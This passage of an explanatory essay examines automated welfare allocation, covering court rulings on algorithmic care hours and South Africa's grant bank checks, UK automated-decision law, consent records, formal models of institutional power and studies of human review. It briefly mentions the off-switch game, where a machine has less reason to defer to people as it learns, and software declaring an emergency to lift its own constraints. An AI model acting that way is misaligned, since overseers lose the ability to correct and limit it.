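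The bank check counts every deposit, whatever it was for. Suppose a woman with no income lets her sister, who has no account, receive 700 rand through hers. That is over the limit, so the software refuses the woman the grant. Under the rules she could appeal, but she could not submit evidence she had left out of her application, and the online form had nowhere to upload a letter from her sister.

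The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants took the government to the High Court in Pretoria. They cited an estimate that outdated databases led the agency to reject 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. The National Treasury answered that the bank check was the most reliable test available, that a scheme of this size needs protection from fraud, and that appeals could correct mistakes.

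In January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala ruled against the government in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). He accepted that a state may check who is entitled to public money, but held that the checks must be reasonable and fair. He found that the database checks relied on records the government knew to be out of date, and that the bank check did not account for why a deposit had been made. He declared the regulations that provided for both invalid. He did not adopt a milder alternative offered by the organisations that brought the case, under which the agency would have reported on how it would repair the bank check and ignored its results in the meantime. He also ordered the agency to accept applications at its offices, limited "income" to regular money from work, business or investments, and allowed people to bring new evidence on appeal.

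Twala also held that the Minister of Social Development makes the regulations, and that the law requires the Finance Minister's agreement only on money. The Finance Minister could not dictate rules designed to reduce the number of people who got the grant. This was part of his reasoning, and he made no separate order about it.

Cost was a more complicated issue in this case than in Arkansas or Poland. The constitution requires the state to take "reasonable" measures "within its available resources" to provide social assistance. The government had said that a narrower definition of income could cost up to 60 billion rand more a year. Twala replied that the state may not save money by adopting rules that exclude people entitled to the grant. But he declined to set the size of the grant, because budgets are the executive's responsibility. He gave the government four months to produce a plan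 for raising it, though the government had asked for about two years.

Twala gave the government leave to appeal in March 2025. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the Treasury's lawyer argued that the High Court had not properly weighed the evidence about the country's finances and had intruded on decisions that belong to the government. allAfrica's *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* reports his estimate that the changes would cost between 93 and 139 billion rand a year. The appeal judges asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online. They reserved judgment, and *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reported on 25 November that the government was still waiting for it. The High Court's findings could therefore still be overturned, and at the time of the hearing the agency was still checking applicants' bank accounts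 every month.

### When an official signs in the United Kingdom

Legislatures can also write the right to a hearing into law before anyone sues. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) describes one such provision, Article 22C of the United Kingdom's data protection law, which took effect on 5 February 2026. It applies to significant decisions that use personal data and are made solely by automated processing. The person affected must be able to get information about the decision, make representations, have a human intervene and contest the result.

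If the council's software cut Ana's hours by itself, she would have all four of these rights. Article 22B is stricter about sensitive data, which includes the health details in her care file. It permits a solely automated decision using such data only if she explicitly consents, or if a law or contract calls for the decision and there is a substantial public interest in it. Her consent would therefore be one basis for the decision, but a council with a suitable statute would not need it.

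The position changes if a care officer reads the software's recommendation and signs it. When a human is meaningfully involved, the decision is no longer solely automated and Article 22C does not apply, even if the recommendation largely determined the result. An officer who approves every proposal without reading it is not meaningfully involved, so the safeguards should still apply. But Ana receives the same letter in both cases, and she would have trouble finding out how long the officer spent on her file. A council also has a reason to put a person at the end of the process, whether or not that person changes anything. (How well human review works in practice is a separate question.)

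Older public law covers part of this gap. Ana may have a right to be heard under the general duty of fairness, and officials must take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they decide. The second duty comes from a 1976 case about school places. The council in Tameside wanted to keep its selective grammar schools, but the Education Secretary ordered it to go ahead with a plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could choose pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to help. Lord Diplock held that he had not informed himself adequately, because he had not found out whether the council could manage without the teachers' help.

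Huq argues that this duty should extend to the software. An officer who relies heavily on a recommendation to cut Ana's care to two hours would then need some reason to think that the program suits this kind of decision and works reliably. If the supplier had tested the program only on people leaving hospital, its recommendation might be a poor guide for someone who has needed a hoist for years. This is Huq's reading of the law and not yet a ruling on AI.

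Even if courts adopt it, the duty would be weaker than Article 22C. The authority mainly decides what inquiries to make, and a court will intervene only if it finds that no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. It isn't sufficient that further checks would have been sensible. Huq thinks this standard is flexible enough, since information about a program becomes more important the more an official relies on the program. The legal scholar Paul Craig, whom Huq discusses, doubts this and suggests closer scrutiny where AI threatens fundamental rights. Craig's worry seems justified in Ana's case. An officer with a supplier's brochure and a good average accuracy figure would probably pass the usual test, although the officer could learn little about her from either.

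### Conditions with exceptions

The Arkansas and Polish courts treated notice and legal authority as constraints on automated allocation. In its final ruling, the Arkansas circuit court did not weigh the department's poor notice against any gain in consistency from having an algorithm, rather than nurses, share out hours. Poland's Tribunal likewise did not ask whether better-targeted training made up for the missing statute. In both cases the rule was invalid, whatever it achieved. If notice, a hearing and legal authority were factors to weigh, an agency could defend itself by proving that its allocation did enough good, just as a large enough gain could always outweigh the 10-point penalty for overriding Ana.

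But benefit and harm mattered at other points in these cases. When the Arkansas recipients asked for temporary protection in 2017, they had to show that they were likely to win and that they would suffer irreparable harm without the protection. The state's emergency rules also let an agency act with less notice when delay would be dangerous. A legislature that writes such an exception has already considered when speed matters more than comment. The agency then has to show that its case fits the exception, and arguing that the new rule is a good one is not enough. Griffen thought the agency's case probably did not fit.

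Remedies are a more serious difficulty for the view that a hearing is a strict condition. Since 2015, judges in England and Wales have generally had to refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different had the authority acted lawfully, except in matters of exceptional public interest. Ana could therefore prove that the council never heard her and still end up with two hours, because the judge predicts that a hearing would have changed nothing. This resembles the software that predicted residents' consent instead of asking for it. The judge asks what the council would have decided, not how much good the cut does, so this is not the same as weighing. But someone denied a hearing can still be left without a remedy if the authority had already made up its mind.

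The South African case fits the pattern least well. The ban on new evidence in appeals looks like a failed condition, and the government conceded that it had to be removed. The bank check is different because Twala was applying a test of reasonableness, under which a court can weigh the risk of fraud, the rate of mistakes and the difficulty of doing better. He objected largely to the check's inaccuracy. Since he accepted that the state may verify incomes, he might well have upheld a check that could distinguish a wage from money sent by a sister. But he would not let the state justify the check by the money it saved from turning away people who qualified.

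These courts asked whether the right body had made the rule, whether it had told people in time to object, and whether someone refused by mistake could get the decision corrected. None asked whether the people affected had consented. An agency can therefore meet all of those conditions and still cut the care hours of a person who objects. In Arkansas, recipients had to take that objection to legislators, whom they failed to persuade.

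The Supreme Court of Appeal could still move South African law towards weighing access to the grant against its cost. If it accepts that the lower court gave too little attention to the Treasury's figures, a blunt automated check may become lawful because a better one would admit more people than the state can pay for. If it upholds the judgment, the government will have to find the money or openly change who is entitled to the grant, a change that a minister would have to sign and defend.

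## How can an allocation system be built to respect human authority?

The judges in Arkansas, Poland and South Africa all ruled on systems that agencies were already using. A council can avoid some of that trouble by making its software establish who may decide before it compares any allocations. For home care, the steps would be:

1. Establish who may settle each matter, and under what law, award or vote.
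2. Remove every allocation that lacks a consent or legal power it needs.
3. Choose the highest-scoring allocation from those that remain.
4. If none remains, return the case to an officer with the reasons.
5. Record the decision, tell everyone it affects, and let them appeal before any visits change.

The objective has a role only in the third step.

Lawyers and councillors have to do most of the first step themselves, however much data there is about residents. They might conclude that Ana alone decides who washes her, that the council needs her agreement to cut an award before it expires, and that the council may reassign any hours it has not promised to anyone. The software would then treat her choice of who washes her as fixed, which is how Nozick suggested treating rights in general, and check for consent only when an option cuts an award.

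### Consent as a change in duties

Singh proposes representing consent by what it changes between two parties. The person who consents gives the other party a power, for example by giving up her objection to a particular act. Suppose the council owes Ana four hours a week until 31 March. If she agrees to give up one hour a week from November to January, the council's duty falls to three hours and returns to four in February. The software keeps a list of who owes what to whom, and her agreement changes an entry in that list. No quantity rises when she agrees, so this representation gives the software nothing to maximise.

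Singh also wants designers to specify which kinds of consent people can give. The council's two-hour minimum could work this way. If Ana offered to give up three of her four hours, the council would have to decline, because under its rules her consent could not reduce its duty below two hours.

A single "yes" in a database leaves out most of what the council needs to know. *Anumati* (2026) describes a fuller record for software agents that deal with one another's policies. An agent can accept, reject or conditionally accept a policy, and it has to respond to every clause, stating whether it understood the clause and whether it disputes it. Acceptance can expire on a set date or when the policy changes, and each record links to the previous one. A record for Ana could look like this:

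| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | One hour fewer each week |
| Purpose | Care for Ben while he recovers |
| Decision | Agreed, on condition that Marta keeps visiting |
| Period | 1 November to 31 January |
| Withdrawal | By telephone, with one week's notice |
| How the council asked | One visit by a care officer |
| Previous answer | Refused to give up two hours |

An officer should be able to read all the terms aloud in a few minutes. Software agents can work through hundreds of clauses, but if the council sent Ana a form that long, she would probably sign it without reading it, as people do with the software licences that Singh criticises. An auditor can start from the record of how the council asked for her agreement, though the record cannot prove that she agreed freely.

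### Power, permission and ability

The software also has to know whose signature has an effect. In 1996 the logicians Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot gave an influential formal account of institutional power, the capacity to change rights and duties by acting within an institution. Its central idea is that one act counts as another:

E_a(A) ⇒_s E_a(B)

This means that, within institution s, a's bringing about A counts as a's bringing about B. In the council's care scheme, Ana's signing the form counts as her releasing the council from an hour of care. If Ben's brother signs the same form, his signature has no such effect. The formula does not refer to welfare, so the power does not depend on how much welfare its use would produce.

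*Allowed, or enabled, that is the question*, a paper on norms in computer systems, observes that such systems generally treat permission to do something as the same as the power to do it. But someone can have the power to make a valid decision without having permission to make it. Suppose the council forbids care officers to approve a cut without visiting the resident, and an officer approves one from her desk. She has broken a rule, but because she holds the office, her approval may still be valid until somebody overturns it. An engineer at the supplier who uses a password to edit the rota has neither permission nor power to change it. If the software logs both changes as "access granted", the council cannot tell whether to discipline an officer or to treat the change as void.

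*Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language eFLINT* (Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2025) describes a programming language that distinguishes ability, permission and power. A council could use a language like this to check the software's design before it runs, its actions while it runs, and its logs afterwards. Van Binsbergen and colleagues argue that no design can prevent every violation, because people interpret the same rule differently and some duties are better left for people to carry out or breach. The council therefore needs ways to remedy violations as well as prevent them. It also needs someone who can translate between lawyers and software experts, since eFLINT is meant for software experts and the people who know care law are mostly lawyers.

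*Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, 2026) compares the powers people hold with what they can actually do at each stage of a process. In its example, an owner leaves goods with a broker to sell. If the broker goes bankrupt, he loses the power to sell the goods, but they are still in his shop, so he can still sell them. If he sells them before going bankrupt, he keeps a power to sell goods that are no longer there. Marino, Sileno and colleagues prove that changing the rules alone never removes an ability, because rules in their model record what people do without stopping them. A council that ends its contract with a supplier should therefore also close the supplier's accounts.

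The second mismatch could affect Ana. If the software finalises the rota on Friday and the letter asking for her answer arrives on Saturday, she has a power to refuse that she can no longer use. Marino and colleagues consider only repairs that take something away, so in their scheme the council would make the rules consistent by deleting her power. They set aside repairs that make new actions possible because those need a separate justification. Ana's award provides that justification, so the council should move the deadline.

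The council also has to control who can change the rules. *JustAct* (2025) describes a framework for organisations that share data, in which software agents must justify each action from recorded agreements and authorisations. Processing can be unjustified because a patient's consent is missing. But the agents can negotiate a new agreement that lets them justify some processing that previously needed a hospital's authorisation. If the council's supplier could amend the list of changes that need Ana's consent, it could get around her refusal without overriding it.

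### The home-care case, step by step

In outline, the weekly review could run like this:

```
options = every allocation within the budget and the two-hour floor
remove any option that conflicts with a resident's own decision

for each option, and each person who would lose hours:
    if there is no valid consent and no legal power to cut:
        remove the option

if no options remain:
    send the case to an officer with the reasons, and stop

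proposal = the highest-scoring option left
if the proposal cuts anyone's hours:
    an officer hears that person and decides

record the decision and notify everyone affected
wait for the appeal period to end before changing any visits
```

Here, consent is "valid" if the right person gave it, it covers the number of hours and the purpose in question, and it has not expired or been withdrawn.

Suppose first that all three residents hold awards until March and nobody agrees to give up any hours. Only (4, 3, 3) remains after the second step, so the software proposes no change.

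Suppose Ana gives up one hour under the record above. The allocations (3, 4, 3) and (3, 3, 4) both score 24 points, so the objective ranks them equally. But Ana gave up the hour on the condition that it go to Ben, which leaves only (3, 4, 3). If the council finds that condition unacceptable, it should tell her and ask again, because she has not agreed to give the hour to Cara.

In a different council, residents might have no fixed awards, and a statute might let officers reassign hours each week after hearing everyone. The allocation (2, 4, 4) would then stay on the list despite Ana's refusal. The officer would have to listen to her but could still approve it, and should record the statute as the basis rather than consent, which Ana did not give.

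### A register instead of a score

The program checks the choice of an allocation, but people make other decisions before and after it. Farzulla recommends a register with one row for each decision point: setting the agenda, listing the options, choosing among them, carrying out the choice, monitoring, appeal and revision. Each row records who is in control, what they control, whom it affects and how much those people have at stake. It also records the act that authorised the controller, the scope and expiry of that authorisation, the threshold for approval, and the remedy if someone refuses or breaks the terms.

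Here is a shortened register for the first case, in a council whose supplier set the value of an hour and whose appeal letter arrived while Ana was in hospital:

| Point of decision | Who controls it | Authorisation | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Care manager | Council policy | In order |
| Options and point values | Supplier | None on record | Missing |
| Selection | Care officer | Council vote, plus consent for cuts | In order for (4, 3, 3), not for (2, 4, 4) |
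| Implementation | Rota team | Officer's signed decision | In order |
| Monitoring | Council auditor | Audit rules | In order |
| Appeal | Independent panel | Statute | Closed before Ana could use it |
| Revision | Supplier | Contract that ended in June | Expired |

Farzulla reports separate findings because a single score can hide which faults are present, and each fault needs its own repair. If the council keeps (4, 3, 3), four of the seven rows are in order, and an official could report a score of 57 per cent. The score would be the same if the supplier had full authority and nobody had authorised the officer, but the problem would be very different. To repair the faults, councillors can vote on the point values, the panel can reopen the appeal, and the council can renew the contract or take over the updates.

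Authorisation in one row of the register does not carry over to the next. If councillors let an officer choose from a list of options for a year, they have not authorised whoever wrote the list, or allowed the officer to choose for a second year. Farzulla has not yet tested the register on any real acts of authorisation. Filling it in would take time, so a council might keep one register for each type of decision and open a separate one only when a resident complains.

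### While Ana has not answered

The system needs a default for the hours while the council waits for Ana's reply. Farzulla counts whoever designs that default as one of the decision-makers, because it takes effect when nobody acts.

If the council can't change Ana's hours until she says yes, she loses nothing by answering late. But if silence counts as agreement, the deadline is her only protection, so it should run from the day somebody actually reached her and pause while she is in hospital. Farzulla warns that a formal veto may give someone little real influence if an automated deadline passes before they can use it. A formal check like the one Marino and colleagues propose would not catch a deadline that is too short, because it tests only whether Ana could use the power at some point.

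Leaving the hours alone is the better default while Ana's award runs, but if she would have agreed to a change, Ben and Cara lose 6 points between them for each week of waiting, at the usual values. If awards lapse automatically, doing nothing protects Ana's hours only until 31 March, when she could lose all four because of an unanswered letter. The council could continue an expiring award from week to week until an officer has decided on a new one.

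Ana may also withdraw her consent later. This ends the permission from then on but does not make the earlier weeks' arrangement wrong. One week's notice gives the council time to find Ben another carer. But the council must not promise Ben that hour permanently, or it will be unable to return it to Ana.

The council should write a rule for emergencies beforehand. If flu leaves enough carers for only six hours instead of ten, and there is no time to ask anyone, the rule could let an officer apply the floor, (2, 2, 2), for one week. Farzulla would have the officer record which requirement she relaxed, why, when the exception ends, and what approval or remedy will follow. If nobody had granted this power in advance, councillors could vote to continue the cuts, but their vote would not retroactively authorise the first week. The software should not declare the emergency itself, because doing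 so would remove the constraints that limit its score.

Residents also need to understand the decision well enough to challenge it. Abiri recommends short letters in plain language, published timetables for review, and remedies that fix the rule as well as the individual result. He wants these measures so that the public will accept automated decisions, but the measures would also help Ana use her rights. If a panel finds that the point values underrate people who need a hoist, correcting only Ana's hours would leave the same mistake in place for everyone else who needs one.

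### Reporting what a refusal costs

The software can calculate how much welfare is lost by respecting the constraints. For Ana's refusal, the loss is 4 points a week. Councillors should know this because, if such losses are common, they may decide to make future awards shorter or to hire more carers.

This figure, like the share of residents who consent, is safe only if nothing in the system acts on it. The software should not use it to decide whom to ask again or to give fewer hours to people who refuse. Officers should not see it before they visit Ana.

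It can also be wrong to attribute the loss to one person. Suppose Ben needs two carers at once, which would take an hour from Ana and an hour from her neighbour Dora. Ana and Dora would each lose 1 point and Ben would gain 6, for a net gain of 4. If both refuse, changing only one answer would gain nothing, because one carer is no use to Ben. The 4 points are lost because of both refusals, so the council should report them as a loss from the rule.

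### Do human reviewers correct the software?

The procedure sends cuts and deadlocks to an officer, which is pointless if she approves whatever appears on her screen. Studies of human review have found that reviewers sometimes judge independently and sometimes defer to the system.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at a selective American university. Two similarly accurate models each scored 19,545 applications, and they put more than 70 per cent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. The researchers randomly chose which model's score admissions officers saw. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed widely.

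That result shows that experts do not always follow a number on a screen, but not that they corrected the models, because officers who never looked at the scores would have produced the same result. The university also used the score only as a rough signal and never admitted or rejected anyone automatically, so the result may not apply to a care officer who is shown a completed proposal and a button marked "approve".

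Lee and colleagues summarise other studies with mixed results on human oversight of algorithms. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a racial gap in which child welfare cases went forward was 20 per cent under the algorithm alone, and the staff who screened calls reduced it to 9 per cent. In Kentucky, judges overrode a recommended default more harshly for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Another study found that human monitors were less likely to step in when a recommendation was among the least accurate.

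Research on courts is similarly mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. It also reports field studies in which people frequently overrode recommendations. In one study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, perhaps because they were better at picking out what mattered in their additional information.

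Frequent overrides do not prove that review works. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposals are wrong. An officer catches 30 of the 50 but also overturns 4 per cent of the 950 correct ones, which is 38. Wrong decisions rise from 50 to 58. A council could test its officers on old cases with known mistakes, and count the mistakes they catch and the correct decisions they overturn.

Officers may also ration their overrides. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker with a limited number of overrides. Suppose she has one left and two more cases to decide. Each case has a 50 per cent chance of offering no improvement, and otherwise an override would gain 2 or 10 points with equal probability. Saving the override for the second case is worth 3 points on average, so she should forgo a 2-point improvement in the first. In records from homelessness services in St Louis, Pokharel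 and colleagues found that overrides towards a type of housing rose when people moved out and freed places. Overrides also peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year. The researchers had to infer the default rule from the records, and staffing could explain the calendar pattern. Still, Ana's refusal should not depend on an officer having an override to spare, so it takes effect in the second step, before the officer sees a proposal.

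The care officer's screen also needs a clear option to reject a proposal and a space to give reasons in her own words. In *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, Talbert (2026) describes how US Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed "release" from the recommendations its risk tool could make. One study estimated that this halved the number of releases. Talbert also warns that reasoning the software has no place for never reaches the official file, and a court reviewing the file cannot tell that anything is missing.

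Checks on the model will not reveal any of this, so a council that wants to rely on human review has to study the reviewers. Canada's assessment of its system for sorting visa applications formally retains officers' discretion, but *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) finds that the peer review of the system dealt mainly with modelling methods rather than how officers made decisions.

### Decisions that only people should make

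*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "non-delegable core" of government decisions that officials may not hand to an algorithm, however well it performs. A decision belongs to the core if it determines fundamental rights, uses coercive power, has irreversible consequences, or needs moral judgement about circumstances that nobody can fully specify in advance. A person must take part in making such a decision, not just review the result afterwards, because somebody must bear responsibility for it and be open to sanction or removal.

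The proposal has an advantage over the off-switch game because it does not claim that people decide better than machines. In the off-switch game, the machine has less reason to defer to people as it learns more. Engin and colleagues expect better software to increase the pressure on officials to defer to it. They cite Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to people who had received welfare payments. The government progressively removed human review, hundreds of thousands of the debts turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable.

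Engin and colleagues argue that an official who writes a program's rules has not already made the decisions in the core, because rules written in advance are inadequate for them. They also reject having one AI system check another, because this makes the chain of review longer without putting a person at the end of it. They accept that software can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect, but say this improves the decision without settling who is accountable for it.

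Their argument shows that somebody must answer for each decision, but it is less convincing on whether that person must take part in each one. In the traditional system they describe, a minister answered to parliament for every decision made under her authority, and she cannot have been present for most of them. A councillor could similarly answer for a program that she approved and can switch off. Their reply about rules written in advance works for decisions that need judgement about someone's circumstances, but not for every coercive decision. A parking fine is coercive, and few people would think it illegitimate just because no official considered it individually.

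Engin and colleagues leave open which welfare decisions belong in the core. Halving the care of someone who cannot get out of bed alone plausibly belongs there, unlike moving a visit by 15 minutes, because it needs judgement about her circumstances and a fall could do permanent harm. The council could reasonably have an officer decide every cut that a resident has not accepted, every refusal of urgent care, and every case in which no option remains. The software could carry out changes that everyone affected has agreed to.

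They also extend the core to patterns that no single decision reveals, and want an institution that can monitor and correct those patterns. Four 15-minute cuts would take an hour from Ana, though each might look too small to need an officer. The software should therefore count a resident's losses over the whole year.

Keeping a decision in the core means that a person makes it, but does not protect Ana's consent. An officer can read her whole file, visit her, take full responsibility and still cut her hours against her will. The council therefore needs a separate rule about when the officer must have Ana's agreement.

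### Ben and Cara's claims

A refusal can leave someone else without care. If Ben has just come home from hospital and cannot wash himself, he may reasonably ask why Ana's signature should matter more than his need. Engin and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they write that a state also fails the public if it declines to use a system that would materially improve people's lives.

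Ana can block a change to her hours only if the council has promised her those hours or the law protects them. Otherwise, the council should listen to her but not ask for her consent, because asking would suggest that her answer settles the matter.

When Ana does have an award, the system can also treat Ben's claim as a constraint. Suppose the law guarantees him four hours while he recovers. The system then rules out every option that gives him fewer, along with every option that takes an hour from Ana or Cara without consent. With only ten hours to allocate, no option remains. The officer can look for another carer, ask Ana or Cara again and explain why, or use a power to vary awards if the council has one. If none of these is available, she has to tell councillors that they have promised more care than they can provide.

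A power to vary awards might apply when someone would otherwise be unable to eat, wash or get out of bed. An authorised body still has to weigh Ana's security against Ben's need when it writes such a power, but it does so in public and before anyone knows whose hours are at stake. Ana can read the test and argue that Ben does not meet it. She could not do that with a total, which might rise because Ben is in danger or because many people would each gain a little.

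Sometimes the power will not apply, and Ben will go without an hour that would have helped him more than it helps Ana. The council can make this rarer by keeping a few hours in reserve and making awards for shorter periods. But shorter awards make it harder for people who depend on a carer to get up in the morning to know whether she will still be coming in the spring.
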